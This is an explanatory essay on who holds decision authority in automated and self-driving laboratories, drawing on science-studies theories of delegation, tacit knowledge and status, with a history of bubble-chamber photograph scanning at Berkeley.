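# Who decides in automated laboratories: authority among bench scientists, automation teams and machines

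## Automated laboratories and the decisions made in them

In an automated laboratory, machines do some or all of the physical work of an experiment, such as measuring out liquids, heating samples and taking readings. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists are the main users. Many of these machines only carry out steps that a person wrote beforehand. In some laboratories an algorithm also chooses which experiment comes next, so a series can run for days or weeks without a person choosing any of the experiments.

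A researcher who works by hand makes most of the decisions in an experiment herself, often without noticing, as when she sees that a solution has turned cloudy and pours it away. Automation divides these decisions. An engineer decides how long the robot shakes a tube, an algorithm chooses the next sample, and somebody, not always the person who asked the original question, decides whether the data are good enough to use. Decision authority is the accepted right to settle a question in an experiment so that others act on the answer. It may lie with the bench scientist, who plans experiments and does them, or used to do them, by hand, or with the automation team (the engineers, programmers and facility staff who build, program and maintain the robots). People may also treat the machine's output as final.

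### Fixed protocols, self-driving laboratories and cloud laboratories

The simplest arrangement is a robot that repeats a programmed protocol. One example is a liquid handler, a mechanical arm that uses pipettes to move measured volumes of liquid between plastic plates on a deck. If the first plate shows that a dose was a hundred times too strong, the robot still fills the remaining plates at that dose, because its program does not use the reading to choose the next step.

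A self-driving laboratory joins robots to an algorithm that selects experiments in a closed loop, so that the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it. *ChemOS*, a paper on software for coordinating laboratory instruments, contrasts this with combinatorial chemistry, in which chemists design the whole campaign before making large families of related compounds. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls an automated laboratory self-driving only if the loop includes both choosing experiments and interpreting results. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describe a system published in 1982, before the name was in use, that adjusted its own mixture of solvents to separate organic compounds better. They date the first published system for optimising a chemical reaction to 1988. It used a robotic arm and a light-absorption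 instrument, and it raised the yield by adjusting the reaction's duration or the amount of one ingredient.

In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues use "closed loop" to mean no human intervention, but add that this often excludes restocking and maintenance. A lab described as closed-loop can therefore still depend on people for these tasks.

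A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose users send instructions and receive data remotely. Tobias and Wahab reserve the term for a subscription service whose customers submit detailed commands as lines of code. Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science — they’re here*, described two companies, Emerald and Strateos, as the first to let anyone with a laptop and a credit card "pay and play", at least in theory. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?*, start-ups use such services to reach equipment they could not afford, pharmaceutical companies use them to run large drug-discovery campaigns, and some universities use them to teach. Tobias and Wahab report that technicians do tasks by hand when these are too hard to automate or not worth the effort, although SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes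 the laboratories as fully automated.

A cloud laboratory runs experiments remotely, but it is not self-driving if the customer writes out every experiment. Philip Romero's group, then at the University of Wisconsin, combined remote experiments with machine selection in a system called SAMPLE. Tobias and Wahab recount how the group's algorithm selected enzyme variants and sent orders to robots at Strateos, which assembled the genes, produced the enzymes and tested them. The system found variants at least 12°C more stable than the starting ones after searching less than 2% of the possible combinations. Strateos has since ended public subscriptions.

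### How common they are in 2026

There seems to be no worldwide count of self-driving laboratories. The nearest figure comes from *LAP* (2026), a paper proposing a common protocol between software agents and instruments. It reports that the Acceleration Consortium, a network assembled at the University of Toronto, has over 30 partner laboratories worldwide. That figure excludes laboratories outside the network, but it suggests some growth since January 2024, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Automating Scientific Discovery* described small-scale use in a few laboratories.

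The fullest recent assessment of what these laboratories can do is *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It reports that most self-driving laboratories now in use operate at the lower levels of autonomy, on a scale that runs from executing defined tasks under supervision to forming new hypotheses. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited impact of the early systems to narrow scope, equipment that worked poorly together and dependence on rules of thumb that people had to supply. These assessments suggest that self-driving laboratories are established in research but remain uncommon, and that most of them choose experiments only within a small range set by people.

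Companies' claims suggest a larger scale. Emerald calculates that a customer who makes full use of its subscription can run 46,620 analytical samples a year, against 8,880 in a traditional laboratory. Tobias and Wahab repeat this comparison, but it is a vendor's figure about its own product. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic "AI science factories" and Periodic Labs $300 million to search for materials in a closed loop, and that several of the best-funded ventures have published little peer-reviewed validation. Funding reflects what investors expect and is weak evidence of how many working laboratories exist.

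Public networks are at an early stage too. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation test-bed programme for linking cloud laboratories. A separate bill before Congress would direct the foundation to establish a national network of these laboratories, according to *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB).

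### One turn of the loop

Researchers often demonstrate the closed loop by mixing colours. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) uses a minimal version of this task to compare ways of choosing experiments. Suppose a robot has red, yellow and blue dye, and a person wants a particular brown. The person has decided that every well (a small cup in a plastic plate) gets 200 microlitres in total, with each dye measured in steps of 10. That allows 231 recipes, which make up the search space, the set of experiments the algorithm may choose from.

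The algorithm proposes a recipe, say 60 microlitres of red, 100 of yellow and 40 of blue. A common method for this is Bayesian optimisation: the program keeps a predicted result for every untried recipe, together with an estimate of how far off the prediction may be, and picks a recipe that looks promising or that it has little information about. Other software translates the recipe into machine steps, such as which bottle to draw from, in what order and how fast. The robot executes the steps and shakes the plate. A camera then measures the colour of the well as three numbers, $R$, $G$ and $B$, and the program calculates their distance from the target values:

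$$d = \sqrt{(R - R_t)^2 + (G - G_t)^2 + (B - B_t)^2}$$

A smaller $d$ means a closer match. The program uses the new result to update its predictions, including those for similar recipes, and proposes the next well. The loop stops when $d$ falls below a threshold that a person set, or when the plate is full.

People shaped the outcome heavily, even though nobody chose the individual wells. If the brown that the person wants needs white pigment, the algorithm can only return the nearest brown that three dyes can make, however many turns it takes. A bubble in a well can also spoil a reading. Unless somebody wrote a check for bubbles, the program will attribute the bad reading to the recipe and steer away from a good range of recipes.

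The translation step also involves a great deal of hidden labour. *LAP* gives the example of the A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory at Berkeley, whose control software handles 28 devices of 16 types through adapters that programmers coded by hand. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that a new kind of experiment still takes extensive manual engineering. They present a system that designs and configures its own set-up from a stated goal. They tested it end to end on a single experiment, the synthesis of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), so laboratories will probably still need engineers for this work for some time.

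### The seven decisions

The loop covers only part of an experiment. Someone has to decide the experiment's purpose beforehand and what the results mean afterwards. Seven decisions matter here, and an imaginary project to find a cheaper liquid for growing baker's yeast illustrates each one.

1. Choosing the question: the head of the laboratory decides to look for a cheaper liquid and not for a faster-growing strain.
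2. Setting the limits: a bench scientist allows between 5 and 40 grams of sugar per litre and rules out an ingredient that clogs the tubing.
3. Choosing the next experiment: after the first plate, a person or an algorithm picks 15 grams of sugar for the next one.
4. Translating it into machine steps: an engineer turns "mix gently" into three slow strokes of the pipette.
5. Intervening in a run: the gripper jams at two in the morning, and a technician decides whether to free it and carry on or to abandon the plate.
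6. Judging the result: the wells at the edge of the plate have partly dried out, and somebody decides whether their readings count.
7. Answering for the claim: another laboratory cannot repeat the published result, and somebody has to explain or correct it.

In a self-driving laboratory, by definition, an algorithm chooses the next experiment. Setting the limits is a different decision, so the classification that Tobias and Wahab describe treats the two separately. As of 2025, they knew of no fully automated laboratory in which the computer also set the limits.

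People also still mostly decide which questions to ask and what to claim. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, argue that existing systems do not decide which question matters or what evidence supports a broader claim. They are promoting their own research system, so they have a reason to stress this gap, but Tobias and Wahab reach a similar view on legal grounds. They point out that no legal system holds a machine liable for damages, so a person has to answer for harm. They recommend that people who understand the experiment approve every plan and every piece of code, and that a supervisor have the power to stop a run. A laboratory can follow these recommendations on paper even when the person approving the code has no practical way to check it.

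### The people

The principal investigator leads a research group, chooses its questions, raises its money, and answers to funders and journals for what it publishes. She usually has a doctorate and long experience in one science. The bench scientists under her are often doctoral students or recent graduates, trained in the methods of their field. They are responsible for an experiment's design and for recording it honestly. Junior researchers also do most of the repetitive work, as Tobias and Wahab note, so a robot changes their working day more than anyone else's.

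Few bench scientists learn much programming. The automation engineer does, usually along with mechanical or electrical engineering, and is responsible for whether the machine does what the protocol specifies, such as dispensing exactly 10 microlitres. But the engineer may know little about yeast. Much of the friction between them starts when a biological instruction such as "mix gently" has to be turned into a machine instruction such as "three slow strokes", because neither person can fully check the other's part of the work.

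A shared laboratory also has a facility manager, often a former scientist or engineer, who is responsible for safety, the budget and the booking calendar. Canty and colleagues point out that centralised facilities face ethical questions about which projects to accept and how to divide machine time. A manager who puts a project at the back of the queue is in practice making a decision about its science. Technicians, whose training is practical, load samples, refill supplies, clean up and deal with jams. They are responsible for doing this work correctly and reporting problems.

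The outside customer of a cloud laboratory may be any of the scientists above, working from another city. The customer is responsible for the instructions and for the conclusions drawn from the data, but has trouble checking how the laboratory handled the samples or finding out why a run failed. Tobias and Wahab list both problems among the drawbacks of the service.

Real laboratories rarely match this list exactly. Tobias and Wahab observe that most people who use self-driving laboratories today also develop them. In a small university group, one doctoral student may write the code, fill the bottles and judge the data.

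### Doing a task and having authority over it

Suppose a robot pipettes all 96 samples on a plate of yeast. The next morning, a bench scientist finds growth in the wells that should contain no yeast. The plate is contaminated, so she throws it out. Although the robot did all the pipetting, she decided whether the plate counted.

Tobias and Wahab write that when a cloud laboratory gives a step to a technician, the technician performs it in as standardised and "robot-like" a way as possible. The customer's code leaves the technician almost nothing to decide.

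It is harder to tell who decides when the judgement itself is written into software. For example, an engineer tired of contaminated plates might add a line that rejects any plate whose empty wells read above 0.1 on the instrument. This is delegation, the handing of a task or decision to another person or to a machine. The bench scientist can still formally overrule the program, but she does not know about the 0.1 cutoff, the program deletes rejected plates from her results table, and the engineer has moved to another job.

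## How science studies explains authority handed to machines and technicians

One could say that the engineer who wrote the 0.1 cutoff rejects the yeast plates, that the program does, or that nobody does. Sociologists and historians in science and technology studies (science studies for short) have argued about cases like this for decades. They watch laboratories at work and read their records to find out how people there come to accept a result. They disagree about how much of a human task a machine can take over, and some think the machine matters less than the standing of the people around it.

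### What people delegate to a device

The best-known account of delegation is *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992), an essay by a French sociologist about a door. Visitors to a building in Paris leave the door open in winter. The occupants can train every visitor to close it, delegate the task to a person by hiring a porter, or delegate it to a device by fitting a hydraulic door closer. To find out how much a device does, Latour suggests listing the work that people would have to do without it.

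A porter needs supervision every day, because even one who has been reliable for two months may fall asleep the next morning. A door closer takes work to install and then needs only some maintenance. Similarly, a technician who inspects plates has to be careful every morning, while an engineer writes the check once. After a year or two, the staff may forget that someone chose the number it uses.

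Latour also argues that devices constrain people in return. He calls the behaviour a device imposes on its users "prescription", a term he takes from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich. A door with a strong spring slams shut, so visitors have to pass through quickly. People who work in the building learn this, but strangers can get a bloody nose. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but the door then needs a firm push, which his grandmother and small nephews could not manage.

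Engineers can choose how strongly to impose a behaviour. Latour gives the example of roadworks, where drivers can be slowed with increasing force by a sign, a mechanical figure waving a flag, or a bump that damages the cars of those who don't slow down. For contaminated plates, a laboratory can similarly tell staff to look at the empty wells, show a warning on the screen, or have the robot drop the plate in the bin. The bench scientist decides what happens to the plate under the first two arrangements but not the third, although all three use the same 0.1 cutoff.

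A device can also limit what each person may change. On Latour's photocopier, anyone may add paper, but a home-made label tells users to leave the toner to the secretary, and red labels seal off the dangerous parts. Laboratory robots often set such limits with passwords. A student may be able to refill the pipette tips, while only the automation team can edit the program.

People do not always comply with such arrangements. Latour admits that he had a mechanic disconnect the mechanism that stopped his car from starting until he fastened his seat belt. He calls a user's contrary action an antiprogram, and he thinks an observer who ignores antiprograms will not understand why a device is built the way it is.

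Latour's examples in this essay are domestic, but a Swedish study applies the same tradition to laboratories. Lee (2025), in *Reassembling Agency*, describes a European laboratory that processes so many biological samples that nobody can know any of them well. The machines introduce noise and the samples vary in strength, so the staff clean the data and make the samples comparable with algorithms that they import from other laboratories and adjust. Lee's informant could not say in principle where noise ended and data began. Lee argues that a laboratory that imports an algorithm also imports choices that people made elsewhere. On this view, a programmer who has never seen the samples may already have decided part of what counts as a result.

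Latour's approach is disputed because he refuses to draw a line between people and things. He writes that he sees only actors, some human and some not, that exchange their properties. Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, objected that sociologists cannot independently find out what a thing contributes. They have to take an engineer's or a scientist's word for it, and so they defer to the experts whose authority they set out to examine. In the yeast laboratory, for example, an observer would have to ask the engineer what the contamination check really does. Latour concedes in a note that imagining a device away has dangers as a method, and says that he uses it only to sketch the idea.

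An editors' introduction to a reprint of Latour's essay offers a milder reading: machines do not think or decide as people do, but their behaviour often plays a comparable role. This reading is easier to accept and leaves decision authority with people, since a machine's output settles a question only if somebody treats the question as settled.

### What a machine can copy

Harry Collins, one of the two critics, later developed his own theory with the philosopher Martin Kusch. In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch (1999) divide actions by whether people mean to do them the same way each time. They call actions that people mean to repeat in this way, such as a golf swing, mimeomorphic, and those that properly vary with the social situation, such as a conversation, polimorphic. The software tester Michael Bolton, who summarises the book on DevelopSense, illustrates the difference with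 driving. Drivers want every gear change to be alike, and most in North America leave it to an automatic gearbox. Merging into traffic, however, depends on what other drivers in that country expect.

According to the theory, a machine can take over many mimeomorphic actions because copying the movements is enough to copy the action. Copying fails for polimorphic actions because the right movements depend on the situation, and people learn to read situations by living among others. *Ways of going on*, which applies the theory to medical practice, adds that some mimeomorphic actions are too complicated to mechanise, which is a separate obstacle from a lack of social understanding. For example, a robot that cannot unscrew a stuck cap may only need a better gripper.

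Much of this rests on what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. In the early 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. The successful ones had been in contact with somebody who had already built one. He later distinguished know-how that nobody has bothered to write down from know-how that lies in a trained body and know-how that people have only as members of a society. He thinks only the last sets a lasting limit on machines.

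In *The Couch, the Cathedral, and the Laboratory*, Knorr Cetina describes a laboratory task that requires a trained body. Molecular biologists sort DNA fragments by length by running them through a gel, and the fragments then appear as bands on X-ray film. The bands are clearest in the middle of the film, stick together near the top and drift apart near the bottom. The scientist therefore has to stop the run when the fragments she cares about have reached the middle. But to time this, she would need to know the fragments' lengths, which the run is meant to measure.

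A researcher could run several trial gels at once to narrow down the answer. The biologists Knorr Cetina discusses did not want to, because every trial multiplied the mixtures they had to prepare. Instead, they were expected to develop an embodied sense of how to handle such problems, and Knorr Cetina describes them as repositories of unconscious experience.

The biologists avoided trial gels because of the labour, but an automation team might have a robot prepare the extra mixtures overnight. The laboratory would then get clear bands without anyone having written down the biologists' feel for the gel. So people's use of tacit knowledge in a task is weak evidence that a machine cannot do it, since the machine may get the same result by a clumsier method that no person would have the patience for.

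Language models are a more serious problem for Collins and Kusch. DevelopSense gives conversation as the standard example of a polimorphic action, and software now converses fluently. A defender can reply with another of Collins's ideas, repair, in which people fix their exchanges with machines, often without noticing. A scientist who reads "incubate at 300°C" in a computer-written protocol for yeast and enters 30 has repaired it. The reply is fair, but it turns a claim about what machines can never do into a question of how often people have to step in, and answering that would require counting the corrections.

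### Agency in grades

Two German sociologists of technology, Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, take a position between these. In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action", 2002), they propose three grades of agency. Something has the lowest grade if it brings about a change, the middle grade if it could also have done otherwise in the same circumstances, and the highest if people can make sense of its behaviour by attributing intentions to it. They also treat an action as spread over everyone and everything that takes part. Rammert's example is a passenger flight, in which the pilots, the autopilot and air traffic control all do some of the flying.

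The colour-mixing robot shows why these grades suit automated laboratories. The device that shakes the plate only brings about a change. The algorithm that picks the recipe could have picked another one. The person who wants a particular brown has an intention, and would explain the whole experiment by that intention. Latour would call all three actors, while Collins and Kusch would mainly distinguish the person from the other two. The grades also distinguish the shaker from the algorithm, which is the difference between older laboratory robots and self-driving laboratories.

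The top grade is less secure because it depends partly on how people talk. Chess players say that even quite simple programs "want" to take the queen. A bigger gap for the study of decision authority is that a high grade does not give a machine permission to act. A committee may veto a sophisticated algorithm's proposed experiments every week, while a single line of code with no alternatives open to it permanently discards plates.

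### Who does the work and who is believed

An older line of research on permission and belief began with human assistants. Steven Shapin's "The Invisible Technician" (1989) is about the laboratory of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher known for his air-pump experiments. Boyle paid assistants to work the pumps, tend the furnaces and record observations. One of them, Denis Papin, carried out many of the later air-pump experiments and wrote much of the text, but the work appeared as Boyle's. Most of the others went unnamed, and they tend to appear in the published accounts when something has gone wrong.

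Shapin explains this by social standing. Boyle's contemporaries thought that a gentleman with his own income was free to tell the truth, and that a paid servant would say what his master wanted. An assistant could therefore do the experiment without being the person whose word established the result. Similarly, in the yeast laboratory, the robot does the pipetting, but readers of the published paper will rely on the word of the scientists who sign it.

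A study of one wealthy man's household in the 1600s is weak evidence for claims about laboratories today, where few people would discount a technician's report because she earns a wage. For the more recent "In the Backrooms of Science" (1994), Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky observed technicians in biology laboratories. The technicians turned physical material, such as cells, into readings that scientists could use, and they maintained the instruments and cell cultures. They learned from experience to recognise signs of trouble, and much of what they learned was not in any manual. The scientists depended on this skill and often could not have done the procedures as well themselves, but they had higher status because status was tied to formal education and writing the papers.

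A person can know whether a result is sound without having the right to say so. For example, a technician may see that a plate is fine apart from one splashed well, but the plate may still be thrown away because nobody has asked her and the procedure gives her no place to record what she saw.

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes occupations as competing for jurisdiction, his term for accepted control over a kind of work. They win it largely by persuading others that their own abstract knowledge offers the right way to define the problem. In the United States, for example, psychiatrists took over much of the treatment of personal unhappiness from the clergy once people came to see it as a medical matter. Abbott also notes that the official boundaries between occupations blur in the workplace, where subordinates take on tasks that officially belong to their superiors.

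Bench scientists and automation engineers can have this kind of contest over a contaminated plate. A bench scientist will probably describe contamination as a biological judgement, while an automation engineer may describe it as quality control, like checking whether a pipette dispenses the right volume. If the laboratory adopts the engineer's description, authority over the cutoff passes to the engineer without anyone needing to announce it. But Abbott was writing about organised occupations with their own training and associations, so his theory is less useful for a small group where one student does both jobs.

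Moving work to another place can also shift authority. In *What Is a Laboratory?*, Knorr Cetina (1999) draws on historians of medicine to show how doctors gained power over patients around 1800. Before then, doctors visited the sick at home, in front of relatives, neighbours and sometimes rival healers. They had to let the patient talk and avoid jargon, frowns and shrugs. Competing doctors gave conflicting advice to show off their skill, and the household chose among them.

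The new clinics in Paris reversed this. Patients came to the doctors, and most were poor and in no position to object. Doctors examined them in groups and often reached their conclusions in Latin, which the patients could not follow. The stethoscope let a doctor listen for signs of disease without relying on the patient's account, and dissection rooms let doctors link those sounds to damaged organs. Knorr Cetina argues that the clinic changed the doctor as well as the patient, since it rewarded a trained ear and made a good bedside manner less useful.

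A scientist who sends her experiment to an automated facility is in some ways like a patient treated in a hospital instead of at home. Her samples are in somebody else's building, the staff discuss them in terms of scripts and error codes, and the instrument's log can count for more than her impression of what went wrong. The comparison is limited because she can usually take her money elsewhere, and a poor patient in Paris could not. Still, it suggests that a bench scientist may lose authority even if the algorithm works poorly and the facility's staff never claim authority for themselves.

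### Whether artificial intelligence changes the pattern

In the same chapter, Knorr Cetina argues that laboratories have always worked by altering both the things they study and the people who study them. A laboratory does not have to take an object as it is, leave it where it is, or wait for an event to happen naturally. Astronomers once had to look through a telescope on a clear night, but they can now analyse digital images on any day. She also describes scientists as methods of inquiry that a field shapes to fit its objects. If she is right, the self-driving laboratory continues a long series of such changes.

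Lee makes this case directly for artificial intelligence. He has observed and interviewed bioscientists on and off since 2011, and found that they often argue about how much to leave to people and how much to machines. He calls this "agencing", which covers both arranging who or what gets to act in a laboratory and judging which arrangement makes for good science. He sorts it into three styles.

In the style he calls concentrated, researchers want to know each specimen closely. His example is a group studying how animals regrow limbs, which photographs a handful of animals every day for weeks. Its members worry about algorithms that process the data too heavily. The panoramic style belongs to laboratories with huge numbers of samples, like the one that imported its cleaning algorithms. Researchers there accept that they cannot know each sample, and they worry about noise and bias. In the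 emergent style, researchers train machine-learning models to find patterns that no one specified in advance. They spend most of their effort selecting and preparing the data, and they worry mainly about whether the model predicts well on data not used in training.

Lee says that real laboratories mix these styles and that each new worry adds to the older ones. He accepts that close knowledge of a specimen is harder to keep when someone else collected the data, perhaps decades ago on another continent, and that new occupations such as data stewards have appeared. But he points out that epidemiologists and quantitative sociologists have long analysed data that others gathered, and he traces the pattern back to the statistics of the 1700s and 1800s. He concludes that artificial intelligence continues an old way of dividing up judgement, and that no wholesale change has happened yet.

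His evidence supports this well for the analysis of data. It is weaker for self-driving laboratories, because the machines in his examples work on material that people decided to collect, whereas an algorithm that orders the next experiment determines which data will exist. This has some precedent, since statisticians have helped design experiments for about a century, but a person used to approve the design before anyone carried it out.

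Knorr Cetina and Silver (2024), in *The Lab as an autonomous agent*, expect a sharper break. Their conference abstract begins with Max Weber, the German sociologist who attributed the effectiveness of large organisations to hierarchy and expert knowledge. They write that laboratories never fitted this description well, because their hierarchy is often weak, intelligence seems to be spread around, and researchers' relations with objects matter more than their relations with one another. They then consider laboratories without people, in which "the problem of human coordination empties out" and the goal becomes building a setting that runs itself. The abstract names chemistry and biology as the fields where such efforts are most advanced, but presents no observations from particular laboratories.

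There is some reason for doubt, because people still restock and maintain these laboratories and write the code that connects their instruments. Sociologists call much of this "articulation work", the unplanned coordination and repair that lets planned work proceed. A technician does it when she discovers that a supplier has changed the shape of its plates, finds the old kind in another laboratory's cupboard, and warns the engineer that the gripper will need adjusting. Latour stretches the term to cover everything that must be in place before a device can work, including what its users learned years earlier.

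If articulation work persists, the coordination that Knorr Cetina and Silver expect to disappear may only have moved from bench scientists to the people who keep the robots running. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants in 1983, observing that automation leaves operators with the tasks its designers could not automate. Interviews with biofoundry staff are one way to find out whether coordination has moved in this way.

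### One rejected plate

Suppose the program in the yeast laboratory has just rejected a plate. Latour would attribute this decision to the whole arrangement rather than to a single person or device. The engineer delegated the checking, but the outcome also depends on the instrument that reads the wells, the results table that leaves out rejected plates, and the staff who have stopped looking in the bin. He would call "the robot rejected it" an ascription, meaning that it credits the whole effect to one part of the arrangement. His example is a sixteenth-century meat roaster in Beaune, on which a little mechanical man appears to turn the spit, although a hidden stone supplies the force after a cook has wound up the mechanism.

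His account would gain support if people changed their behaviour around the program without anyone telling them to. For example, students tired of losing plates might put plain water in the wells that should contain growth liquid without yeast. Little grows in water, so even contaminated plates would pass the check. To test whether the machine itself made the difference, the laboratory could have a technician apply the same 0.1 rule by hand for a month. If the students cheated just as much, they would be responding to the rule, and delegating it to a machine would explain little.

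Collins and Kusch would say that people made the decision and the program only compared two numbers. Someone with a biologist's understanding had to decide that a reading above 0.1 meant contamination, and that person was thinking of ordinary plates. If the laboratory switches to a naturally cloudy growth liquid, the program will reject every plate, but an experienced bench scientist would see at once that the rule no longer applies.

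That is an easy test for the theory to pass, since nobody expects a fixed rule to adapt. A harder test would have a language-model agent judge plates whose value depends on more than the readings. Such an agent is software built on a large language model that plans steps and calls tools or instruments. One plate might hold the last sample of a strain. On another, the contamination might matter more than the experiment, as in 1928, when Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould on a spoiled dish had killed the bacteria around it. If the agent judged such plates as well as experienced staff do, including kinds it had never seen before and without anyone correcting it, that would be strong evidence against Collins and Kusch.

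Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer would divide the decision among the engineer, the program and the instrument, with the fixed check at the lowest grade. A program that adjusted its own cutoff based on past plates would rank higher. If staff began asking why this new program had rejected a plate, instead of who had set the cutoff as they did before, the grades would reflect a real difference in authority. If they kept accepting rejections without comment, the grades would describe the software but not explain authority.

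Research on status suggests asking who could get the plate back. If a technician says the growth came from a single splash and the other wells are sound, Shapin's account predicts that her word will count for less than the principal investigator's, even if both point to the same well. Barley and Bechky's findings suggest that colleagues may well trust her about the splash and still leave the decision to somebody with a doctorate. An observer could test this by comparing many such disputes. If good evidence got plates back no matter who presented it, status would matter less than these authors suppose.

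Abbott and Lee would expect different alliances. If disputes follow jurisdiction, as Abbott would expect, the biologists will oppose the engineers over who sets the cutoff. If disputes follow Lee's styles, members of each group will disagree among themselves. Some people will want to look at the plate themselves, others will care only that the laboratory treats all plates alike, and those who train the algorithm will ask how the missing plates affect its predictions. Knorr Cetina and Silver's suggestion implies that a truly autonomous laboratory would have few such arguments, so a long trail of messages there between the scientists and the automation team about rejected plates would be evidence against their suggestion.

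An observer could not make most of these comparisons in the laboratory as it stands, because the program hides rejections. People don't dispute rejections they can't see, and an outsider who saw no disputes might wrongly conclude that everyone agreed with the cutoff. The laboratory would first have to record every rejected plate, with its readings and the rule the program applied, and show that record to the people whose experiments used the plates.

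## Bubble-chamber photographs and gene sequencing: automation before robots chose experiments

Particle physicists had a much larger version of the rejected-plate problem in the late 1950s. Their detectors produced more photographs than they could look at, and someone had to decide which ones were worth measuring. Geneticists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they began to read DNA in bulk. In both fields people still chose the experiments, but they disagreed about who or what should read the results.

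Peter Galison tells the physicists' story in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle detectors. In *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (1992), he argues that each proposal for handling the large number of bubble-chamber photographs was also an argument about what it meant to be a physicist, and even a human being.

### What the photographs showed

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid, often hydrogen, on the point of boiling. An electrically charged particle passing through it leaves a trail of tiny bubbles, which cameras photograph within a few milliseconds. A magnet bends the particle's path, and a tighter curve means less momentum. Particles without charge leave no trail, so physicists have to infer their presence. If one track stops and two new ones form a V a few centimetres further on, an uncharged particle has probably crossed the gap and broken up into two charged ones.

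The physicist Luis Alvarez led the bubble-chamber work at Berkeley. In his Nobel lecture, *Recent Developments in Particle Physics* (1969), he recalls hearing about the bubble chamber in 1953 from its inventor, Donald Glaser, whose own chamber was a glass bulb about a centimetre wide. Alvarez's group started up a chamber 72 inches long in March 1959. Grasselli (1960), in *Automatic Scanning and Measuring of Bubble Chamber Photographs*, reports that the chamber produced a set of three views every 12 seconds. Each picture usually held 20 or 30 tracks from the beam alone, and only about one frame in ten contained an event the physicists wanted.

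### What scanners, measurers and programs did

A scanner looked at film frame by frame on a projection table and noted where the interesting events were and what type they seemed to be. Many scanners were women. *Scanning bubble chamber pictures* (1974), a photograph from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows two of them, Gilberte Saulmier and Inge Arents, at their tables.

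*Analysis of Bubble Chamber Data* (Humphrey and Rosenfeld, 1963) describes how Alvarez's group organised this work. Scanners followed written instructions for each experiment, and "key-punch girls" copied their forms onto punched cards. A physicist then chose which class of events to measure. The measuring machine was called the Franckenstein, after its designer, Jack Franck. Its operator centred a cross hair on a track and pressed a foot pedal to move along it, while the machine kept the cross hair on the track. In one year in the early 1960s, about 100 people found some 200,000 events in a million sets of views and measured half of the events.

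The physicists decided what counted as interesting, but they depended on the scanners to find it. If a scanner passed over an event, no physicist would see it unless somebody scanned the film again. The group usually rescanned film at least once. *Human Computers as Instruments*, a paper about people who calculated and scanned for scientists before electronic computers, argues that scientists treated them as instruments and trivialised the thinking involved. Its cases come from Harvard and Bristol, but the criticism also fits Berkeley's division of labour and recalls Shapin's invisible technicians.

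Scanning staff lost some authority to software well before any machine could find an event. At first, they sketched each event for the measurers and guessed which particles had made the tracks. By 1960, according to Grasselli, they normally recorded only the event's shape, such as two tracks leaving one point, because programs were taking over the interpretation.

The main program for this was KICK. It tried out possible identities for the particles, and for each one it adjusted the measured values until the event obeyed the laws of conservation of energy and momentum. It kept the adjustments as small as possible by minimising

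$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - x_i^m}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $x_i^m$ is a measured value, such as an angle, $x_i$ is the adjusted value, and $\sigma_i$ is the estimated uncertainty of the measurement. A large $\chi^2$ means that the program had to stretch the measurements well beyond their likely errors, so the proposed identity is probably wrong.

Physicists had previously made these adjustments by hand, and an experienced one could typically finish only a few a day. Alvarez recalls a distinguished visitor who was upset to find a pile of unanalysed events while much of the group was writing programs. The visitor wanted the programmers to analyse the events by hand. Alvarez refused because he expected the programs to produce far more physics over the following years.

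The program handled routine cases, but when more than one identity fitted, a physicist had to choose between them. The programmers had already influenced which cases were doubtful. Humphrey and Rosenfeld explain that the group roughly doubled one estimate of measurement error to allow for unpredictable effects, and did not let the final uncertainties fall below a realistic minimum. A larger $\sigma_i$ makes $\chi^2$ smaller, so more identities pass. Like the 0.1 cutoff for yeast plates, this choice would be hidden from anyone who saw only the program's output.

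The physicists also used software to test their own judgement. Bumps in their graphs could indicate new particles, but Alvarez had long suspected that many of the published ones were due to chance. At his suggestion, a colleague wrote GAME, a program that generated a hundred graphs with only random bumps. The group mixed the real graph in with these and voted on which bumps looked significant. In the first trial, the experimenter did not know that his own graph was included. He had been confident about his bump, but he passed over it and picked two of the fakes.

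### Berkeley and CERN

Alvarez was willing to automate measurement and calculation, but he wanted people to keep finding the events. He thought people had a natural ability to scan pictures, better than anything engineers could build into a computer, and that laboratories should use it. Humphrey and Rosenfeld give the narrower reason that computers of the time were rather bad at recognising patterns but much better at counting and measuring.

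His group could also cite a discovery as evidence. In 1956 the group had no professional scanners, so the physicists read the film themselves. They were looking for "strange" particles, which lasted far longer than theory then predicted, and at first recorded nothing else. But they kept noticing tracks in which a negative particle came to rest and then seemed to produce a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The obvious candidate for the negative particle was a pion, but a negative pion could not decay at rest in hydrogen.

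The muon tracks were also too similar in length for the particles to have decayed in flight. The physicists eventually learned that the particle coming to rest was itself a muon. It had pulled a nucleus of ordinary hydrogen and one of heavy hydrogen so close together that they fused, and the energy released had thrown the muon out.

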